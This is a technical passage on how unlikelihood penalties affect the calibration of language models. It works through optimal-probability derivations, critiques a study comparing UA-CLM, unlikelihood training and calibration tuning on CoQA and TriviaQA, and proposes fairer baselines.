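The penalty makes the model's probability too low for the repeated token and too high for every other token. Suppose the repeat is "rose", and the true frequencies are 0.5 for "rose", 0.3 for "climbed" and 0.2 for "grew". The optimal probabilities at α = 1 are then 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. Greedy decoding would choose "climbed", although "rose" is correct more often. A developer trying to stop loops may welcome this, but the distortion raises the average likelihood loss in this context by 0.06, which corresponds to about 6% higher perplexity.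 This may help explain why the token-level penalty raised perplexity in Welleck and colleagues' experiments.

With several candidates, new words can gain a lot of probability. For example, if two repeats have true frequencies of 0.6 and 0.3 and a new word has a frequency of 0.1, the optimal probabilities at α = 1 are about 0.51, 0.23 and 0.26. The new word's probability is more than two and a half times its true frequency, and higher than that of the second repeat, which is three times as common.

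Lowering the odds of a repeat in this way need not affect AUROC. With a single candidate, the formula preserves order, so applying it equally to every answer compared would worsen calibration but leave the ranking unchanged. The ranking can change if the penalty applies only to some answers. For example, a repeat that is right half the time would receive a probability of 0.33, and would rank below a word that is right 40% of the time in a context with no penalty, which would keep 0.40.

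Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues found surprisingly effective at calibrating other networks, generally wouldn't undo this distortion. It applies a single temperature, chosen on separate data, to every prediction. If the model gives a repeat a probability of 0.33 and its only alternative 0.67, no finite temperature will restore both to the correct value of 0.5.

### Penalising every other token

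The distortion disappears if every token except the observed one is a candidate, whether or not it is a repeat. The expected loss is then

$$\sum_j\bigl[-q_j\log p_j-\alpha(1-q_j)\log(1-p_j)\bigr].$$

When the model's probabilities match the true ones, $p_j=q_j$, the loss's slope with respect to each token's probability is α − 1. Because the slope is the same for all tokens, moving a little probability from one to another does not lower the loss. The loss is convex (it curves upwards everywhere), so this point is its minimum, which makes the combined loss proper for any positive α. The bias against repeats comes from penalising them without penalising new words equally, rather than from the formula −log(1 − *p*) itself.

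### Penalising answers labelled wrong

The calculation changes when the training data consist of answers that people have marked right or wrong. Suppose a particular one-token answer is right with frequency $q$ across a set of similar questions. Right cases receive the likelihood loss, −log *p*. Wrong cases receive only the penalty, −α log(1 − *p*), because nobody has supplied a correct answer to reward. The expected loss is

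$$-q\log p-\alpha(1-q)\log(1-p),$$

and its minimum is at

$$p=\frac{q}{q+\alpha(1-q)}.$$

At α = 1, this equals $q$, and the loss is the ordinary binary log loss, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) proves is strictly proper. An answer that is right half the time would receive a probability of 0.33 with α = 2 and 0.67 with α = 0.5.

Without the penalty, the model would train only on the cases where the answer was right, and the optimum would be *p* = 1 however often the answer was wrong. The penalty therefore adds the information about errors that calibration needs. In the example with the repeat, the likelihood loss already included this information, because every occurrence of another word lowered the probability of "rose", so the penalty counted the same evidence a second time.

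This result holds only if the proportion of right and wrong labels in training matches the proportion in use. If an answer is right 80% of the time, but the developer balances the data so that half of its examples are labeled right and half wrong, the optimal probability at α = 1 is 0.5 instead of 0.8.

*Calibration-Tuning* applies the same principle to a yes-or-no judgment. It shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and trains the "yes" or "no" response with a log loss. The model's reported confidence is then separate from its probability of writing the answer. Unlikelihood training uses the same probability for both, so a calibrated model that gives an answer a probability of 0.6 would also write it only 60% of the time under ordinary sampling.

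### Longer answers

When an answer has several tokens, α = 1 no longer guarantees calibration. Suppose a three-token answer is right 80% of the time, and the penalty applies separately to each token whenever the answer is wrong. If each token's probability can vary independently, the optimum for each is 0.8. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.8³, or 0.51, although the average token probability is still 0.8. A five-token answer would have a probability of 0.33.

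The whole-statement penalty, $-\log(1-P)$, avoids this problem in principle, because its optimum at α = 1 is $P=0.8$ for text of any length. However, it barely changes the model on long texts.

Synonyms are also a problem, because softmax probabilities can't add up to more than one. If "12" and "twelve" are both right 90% of the time, their label frequencies add up to 1.8, so the model can't give both a probability of 0.9.

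### From the optimum to a trained model

All these results describe the best probabilities for one idealised context. Real models share weights across contexts, so they may be unable to produce those probabilities. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) give an example using logistic regression, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve. In their data, the true probability is 0 on the left, 0.5 in the middle and 1 on the right. The curve can't reproduce these steps, so the fitted model is badly miscalibrated even though it minimises a proper loss. A constant prediction of 0.5 would have been perfectly calibrated.

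Overfitting can also harm calibration. An answer to a given question is usually either right or wrong, so a frequency such as 0.8 describes a group of questions that the model cannot tell apart. A large model can memorise the individual labels instead, which moves its training probabilities towards 0 and 1. Guo and colleagues describe how an image classifier that already labelled nearly all its training images correctly could still reduce the likelihood loss by becoming more confident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) also lists overfitting, along with a mismatch between model and data, as a reason why proper losses can produce poor calibration.

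Evidence from language models suggests that the choice of loss affects calibration but doesn't fully determine it. In more than 650 evaluations, Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models were usually well calibrated when they answered without first reasoning step by step. Later training often made them overconfident. They also compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The pretrained version and one fine-tuned with the likelihood loss were better calibrated than one also trained with DPO, which does not use a proper loss.

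Ordinary likelihood fine-tuning can still worsen calibration. In *Calibration-Tuning*, it raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of LLaMA-2 7B from 13.8% to 22.7%. Accuracy also rose, from 31.4% to 49.3%, and the paper cautions that this makes the two ECE values hard to compare directly.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy rose in every case, but so did expected calibration error (ECE). ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.24 for Qwen3 4B and from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B. They calculated ECE over all four options of each question, whereas many studies include only the chosen answer. Instruction tuning can combine several training methods, so the comparison doesn't show how much any one loss function contributed to the increase in ECE.

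Fine-tuning also unpredictably changes how well a model's confidence ranks its outputs by quality. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 216 combinations of model, task and confidence score before and after likelihood fine-tuning. The ranking became worse in 112 combinations (43 of them statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 significant). A change in confidence after unlikelihood training may therefore come from fine-tuning itself rather than the penalty. Separating the two effects requires a comparison with a model trained on the same data without the penalty.

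## Unlikelihood as a comparison method in fine-tuning for uncertainty

In *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models with Uncertainty-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo (2024) compared ordinary likelihood fine-tuning with unlikelihood training and with their own loss, UA-CLM. They tested two Llama models on two sets of questions, and UA-CLM had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in all four combinations. Unlikelihood training had a higher ECE than ordinary fine-tuning in three of them and a much lower one in the fourth. The unlikelihood results are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify which tokens the penalty applied to or how much weight it had.

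### How UA-CLM works

UA-CLM stands for uncertainty-aware causal language modelling. It acts on entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

With a vocabulary of four tokens, entropy is 1.39 if each token has a probability of 0.25, but 0.17 if one token has 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each.

The loss has two terms. When the model predicts the wrong next token, the loss falls as entropy rises, so training makes the model less certain. When the prediction is right, the loss falls as entropy falls, so training makes the model more certain. The reasoning comes from decision theory. A wrong answer does less harm if high uncertainty prompts the user to check it, and a right answer is more useful if the user doesn't have to check it.

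Entropy doesn't depend on which token has which probability. A model that gives "Sydney" 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.4 as the capital of Australia has the same entropy as one with the two numbers swapped. Changing a model's entropy therefore changes how sure it is, but provides no information about which answer is right.

Raising entropy differs from applying an unlikelihood penalty, even when both act on the same mistake. The entropy-raising push on each logit is $p_i(-\log p_i-H)$, where $H$ is the entropy. It is positive for tokens less probable than $e^{-H}$ and negative for more probable ones. The table uses invented probabilities for the capital of Australia to compare this push with that of an unlikelihood penalty on "Sydney" at α = 1. It leaves out the likelihood term and any extra weights in the losses.

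| Next token | Probability | Push that raises entropy | Push from the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney (wrong) | 0.60 | −0.33 | −0.60 |
| Canberra (right) | 0.20 | +0.11 | +0.30 |
| Melbourne | 0.15 | +0.13 | +0.23 |
| Perth | 0.05 | +0.10 | +0.08 |

Raising entropy evens out the probabilities, so the probability of "Perth" rises almost as much as that of "Canberra". The unlikelihood penalty instead raises the probabilities of the other cities in proportion to their current values.

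An unlikelihood penalty can therefore leave a model more certain of a wrong answer. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.60 to "Sydney", 0.38 to "Melbourne" and 0.02 to "Canberra". If the penalty removed "Sydney" and the other two kept their proportions, "Melbourne" would rise to 0.95 and entropy would fall from 0.75 to 0.20 nats. In fine-tuning, the likelihood term counteracts this by also raising "Canberra", but the unlikelihood loss does not reward the model for being unsure when it is wrong.

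### Four measures of uncertainty

Krishnan and colleagues tested whether uncertainty could identify wrong answers, using four measures:

- Token entropy is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the answer.
- Perplexity, here calculated over the answer, depends only on the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote.
- Predictive entropy is the entropy over whole answers, which researchers estimate by sampling several answers to the same question.
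- Semantic entropy is similar, but it first groups the sampled answers by meaning.

Token entropy can differ between two cases where perplexity is the same. Suppose a model writes a token with a probability of 0.5. The token's contribution to perplexity is the same whether the remaining probability belongs to one other token or to fifty others at 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.69 in the first case and 2.65 in the second.

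Semantic entropy accounts for the many ways to word one answer. Suppose six of ten sampled answers are "Canberra", three are "It's Canberra" and one is "Sydney". Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 0.90. Grouping the nine that mean Canberra gives 0.33, which better reflects the model's uncertainty about the fact. Answers are usually grouped by using another model to check whether each of two answers implies the other. Semantic entropy can also guide training. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* uses it to teach models when not to answer, without needing labels for the correct answers.

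UA-CLM trains token entropy directly, so a test based on token entropy favours it somewhat. Semantic entropy is a more independent test because it depends on whether the sampled answers agree in meaning.

The study used AUROC to score how well each measure separated wrong answers from right ones. It also considered selective generation, in which a model answers only when its uncertainty is low enough. Selective generation is usually scored by the area under the accuracy–rejection curve (AUARC). To calculate it, researchers rank the answers by uncertainty, reject the most uncertain ones step by step, and average the accuracy of the remaining answers across the steps.

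Suppose a model answers four questions, and only its third most certain answer is wrong. Its accuracy is 100% on its most certain answer, 100% on its top two, 67% on its top three and 75% on all four, for an average of 85%. If the wrong answer had been the least certain, the average would have been 94%.

AUARC depends on both accuracy and how well the model ranks its answers. Over many questions, a model that is right 90% of the time but ranks its answers at random scores about 0.90. A model that is right half the time but ranks every right answer above every wrong one scores only 0.85, even though its AUROC is 1 and the first model's is 0.5. A higher AUARC therefore shows that a training method has improved a model's uncertainty estimates only if accuracy stayed the same.

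### Results on CoQA and TriviaQA

Krishnan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Gemma with 2 billion. These models are old, so the differences between losses matter more than the absolute scores. The training questions came from two datasets with free-form answers. CoQA consists of conversations about a passage that the model can read, while TriviaQA tests general knowledge. They trained with LoRA for three passes over 20% of the data and repeated each run with three random seeds.

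The ECE of the Llama models was:

| Dataset and model | Likelihood only | Unlikelihood | UA-CLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, 7B | 0.0343 | 0.0588 | 0.0094 |
| CoQA, 13B | 0.0323 | 0.0595 | 0.0084 |
| TriviaQA, 7B | 0.2407 | 0.3111 | 0.2090 |
| TriviaQA, 13B | 0.2241 | 0.1517 | 0.1365 |

UA-CLM reduced ECE by about three-quarters on CoQA, where ECE was already low. On TriviaQA, the harder dataset, it reduced ECE by 13% for the smaller model and 39% for the larger one, so most of the error remained. The smaller model's confidence still differed from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average.

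On CoQA, unlikelihood training raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 71% for one model and 84% for the other. On TriviaQA, it raised the smaller model's ECE by 7.0 percentage points but lowered the larger model's by 7.2, more than four-fifths of the reduction UA-CLM achieved. These results therefore don't support a general claim that unlikelihood training harms calibration.

The larger model's AUROC results on TriviaQA favoured unlikelihood even more, with unlikelihood beating UA-CLM on three of the four uncertainty measures. UA-CLM's confidence was closer to its accuracy on average, but unlikelihood was better on most measures at separating right answers from wrong ones. That separation may matter more to a developer who wants to flag doubtful answers. The developer can often correct poor calibration afterwards by mapping each confidence level to the accuracy observed at that level.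 If that mapping always increases, it leaves AUROC unchanged, so it can't fix poor separation.

Unlikelihood training also lowered accuracy on CoQA but not on TriviaQA, which could account for part of the higher ECE on CoQA. If an overconfident model becomes 2 percentage points less accurate and its confidence stays the same, its ECE rises by about 2 points. The absolute increases in ECE on CoQA were only 2.5 and 2.7 points, so even a small loss of accuracy could matter. If the model were underconfident, the same loss of accuracy would lower its ECE.

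The study doesn't specify which confidence score it used for ECE. This choice can change the result, because a whole answer of several tokens has a lower probability than its tokens do on average. Entropy isn't a probability, so it would need to be converted before it could be compared with accuracy.

Two smaller reasons for caution are that the paper gives different accuracies for the 7B model on TriviaQA in separate tables and that it leaves unlikelihood out of several further experiments. *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-tuning*, a later version for ICLR 2026, claims in its abstract that the new loss consistently improves calibration over standard fine-tuning, which agrees with the ECE results above. The abstract makes no claim about unlikelihood.

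These scores come from models tested after fine-tuning on questions, and later training could change them again. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* reports that models tend to become poorly calibrated when trained on human preferences, and proposes further fine-tuning as a remedy. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues study calibration under both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and add calibration to the aims of reinforcement learning. Neither approach depends on penalising particular tokens during the first round of fine-tuning.

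### Which tokens did the baseline penalise?

Krishnan and colleagues say only that they implemented the loss of Welleck and colleagues. That loss has a token-level version, which penalises earlier words in the text, and a sequence-level version, which penalises repeated phrases in the model's own output. They do not report the rule for choosing candidates or the value of α.

The token-level version would suit CoQA badly. Suppose a passage states that a company was founded in Oslo and that its profits rose in Europe, and the question is where profits rose. When the model learns to answer "Europe", the penalty does not apply to that word because it is correct, but "Oslo", "company" and nearly every other word in the passage become candidates for the penalty. If the answer to another question is "yes", "Europe" becomes a candidate too.

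The model would therefore learn to prefer words from outside the passage. For example, in a group of similar questions, a word from the passage might be right 60% of the time and an outside word such as "yes" 40% of the time. With α = 1, the token-level loss halves the odds of the passage word, so the probability that minimizes the loss falls from 0.60 to 0.43. A model that chooses the most probable word would now answer "yes", and its accuracy would drop from 60% to 40%. At this value of α, the model would choose the outside word whenever the passage word is right less than two-thirds of the time.

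This distortion does not occur if the only two plausible answers both come from the passage, because the penalty then applies to whichever one is wrong.

Many CoQA answers repeat words from the passage, so a penalty on earlier words could explain the lower accuracy on CoQA. On TriviaQA, the context is mostly the question, which usually doesn't contain the answer. The penalty would therefore interfere less with correct answers, which fits the fact that accuracy didn't fall similarly there. This explanation is an inference, since the study doesn't confirm that the penalized candidates were earlier words. It also doesn't explain why ECE on TriviaQA rose for one model and fell for the other.

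One could test this explanation by measuring calibration separately for answers that appear in the passage and answers that don't. If the explanation is right, unlikelihood training should make the model underconfident in the answers from the passage and overconfident in the others. In the example above, the passage word is right 60% of the time but has a probability of 0.43, while the outside word is right 40% of the time but has a probability of 0.57. ECE can't show this pattern because it counts a gap in either direction as an error.

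Another complication is that the training loss covers the whole prompt, including the passage. With a 300-token passage, a 20-token question and a 3-token answer, the answer makes up about 1% of the training positions. A loss that weights every position equally would mostly train the model to predict the passage. Token-level unlikelihood would mostly discourage repetition in the passage, which has little to do with whether the model knows the answer. Most of UA-CLM's training signal would also come from the passage, but it would at least train the model to recognize when its own predictions are wrong.

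If Krishnan and colleagues used the sequence-level version instead, the penalty probably rarely applied to the answers, because a reply such as "Europe" is too short to contain a repeated phrase. It would matter only if the model kept writing past the end of the answer.

### A fairer unlikelihood baseline

UA-CLM differs from the original unlikelihood loss in that it uses the model's own mistakes and changes entropy instead of lowering the probability of chosen tokens. When UA-CLM does better, the comparison can't show which of these differences was responsible.

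A useful control would apply the unlikelihood penalty to the model's most probable token whenever that token is wrong. If the model ranks "Sydney" first and the correct answer is "Canberra", the negative candidate would be "Sydney", whether or not it appears in the question. This needs no extra labels because the training text already contains the correct token. The control would act on wrong predictions, as UA-CLM does, so any remaining difference between the two methods would be due more to the form of the loss.

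This control wouldn't produce perfectly calibrated probabilities either. With α = 1, the loss for a top token that is right 80% of the time would be lowest at a probability of 0.67. But fine-tuned models are often overconfident, and the two errors might cancel. If fine-tuning had raised the model's probability for such tokens to 0.89, its odds would be 8 to 1 instead of the correct 4 to 1, and halving them would bring the probability back to 0.80. A researcher would have to choose α using separate data, since the right value depends on how overconfident the model is.

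The control would also make uncertain predictions more even. If there are only two possible tokens, right 60% and 40% of the time, then with α = 1 the penalty lowers the probability of the more common token until the two are equal. If the other token moves ahead, the penalty lowers its probability instead. Both probabilities settle around 0.5, which gives the highest possible entropy for two tokens. Penalising wrong top tokens would therefore have some of the same effect as UA-CLM, although choosing between tied tokens could reduce accuracy.

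Another control would be to sample whole answers from the model, compare them with the reference answers, and apply likelihood training to the right ones and the unlikelihood penalty to the wrong ones. For one-token answers, setting α = 1 then gives the correct probabilities in principle, as long as the training data keep the natural proportion of right and wrong answers. This would test a form of unlikelihood training that has a theoretical connection to calibration, unlike the version designed to reduce repetition.

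### Calibration tuning needs a different test

The study's comparison with calibration tuning has different problems. Calibration tuning, introduced by Kapoor and colleagues, has the model judge its own answer by choosing between "i" for no and "ii" for yes. The model's confidence is the probability of "ii" after the two probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

Besides the loss on this choice, a second term keeps the model's predictions for the answer itself close to those it made before calibration tuning. This term uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. It is meant to stop the training from changing the answers whose correctness the model has to judge. But token entropy and perplexity should also change little as a result, because both depend on the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

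None of the four uncertainty measures uses the model's choice between "i" and "ii", so they can miss most of what calibration tuning teaches. A calibration-tuned model might produce a wrong answer with low token entropy and still assign a low probability to that answer being correct when prompted.

Kapoor and colleagues' own results show how much the choice of confidence score matters. They tested LLaMA-2 7B on MMLU:

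| Model and source of confidence | ECE |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, probability of the answer token | 22.7% |
| Instruction-tuned, asked whether its answer is correct | 15.3% |
| Calibration-tuned, asked whether its answer is correct | 12.1% |

Asking the question accounts for 7.4 of the 10.6 percentage points of improvement, and the extra training for the other 3.2. The training also raised the share of correct judgements from 53% to 64%, so it made the model better at recognising its mistakes as well as adjusting its confidence.

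For calibration tuning, Krishnan and colleagues used already released checkpoints instead of training new ones on their own data. Those checkpoints were trained on a large collection of multiple-choice questions, while the models for the other methods were trained on questions from CoQA or TriviaQA. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the training data.

Retraining would have been practical, since Kapoor and colleagues found in a later paper that a thousand graded answers were enough to outperform their baseline methods. But retraining might not have made calibration tuning look better. In the original experiments, ECE was slightly higher when calibration tuning used data from the same sources as the instruction tuning before it (13.2%) than when the sources were different (12.1%). A fair comparison would train on graded answers to CoQA and TriviaQA questions, then use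 the model's own judgement of each answer as its confidence.
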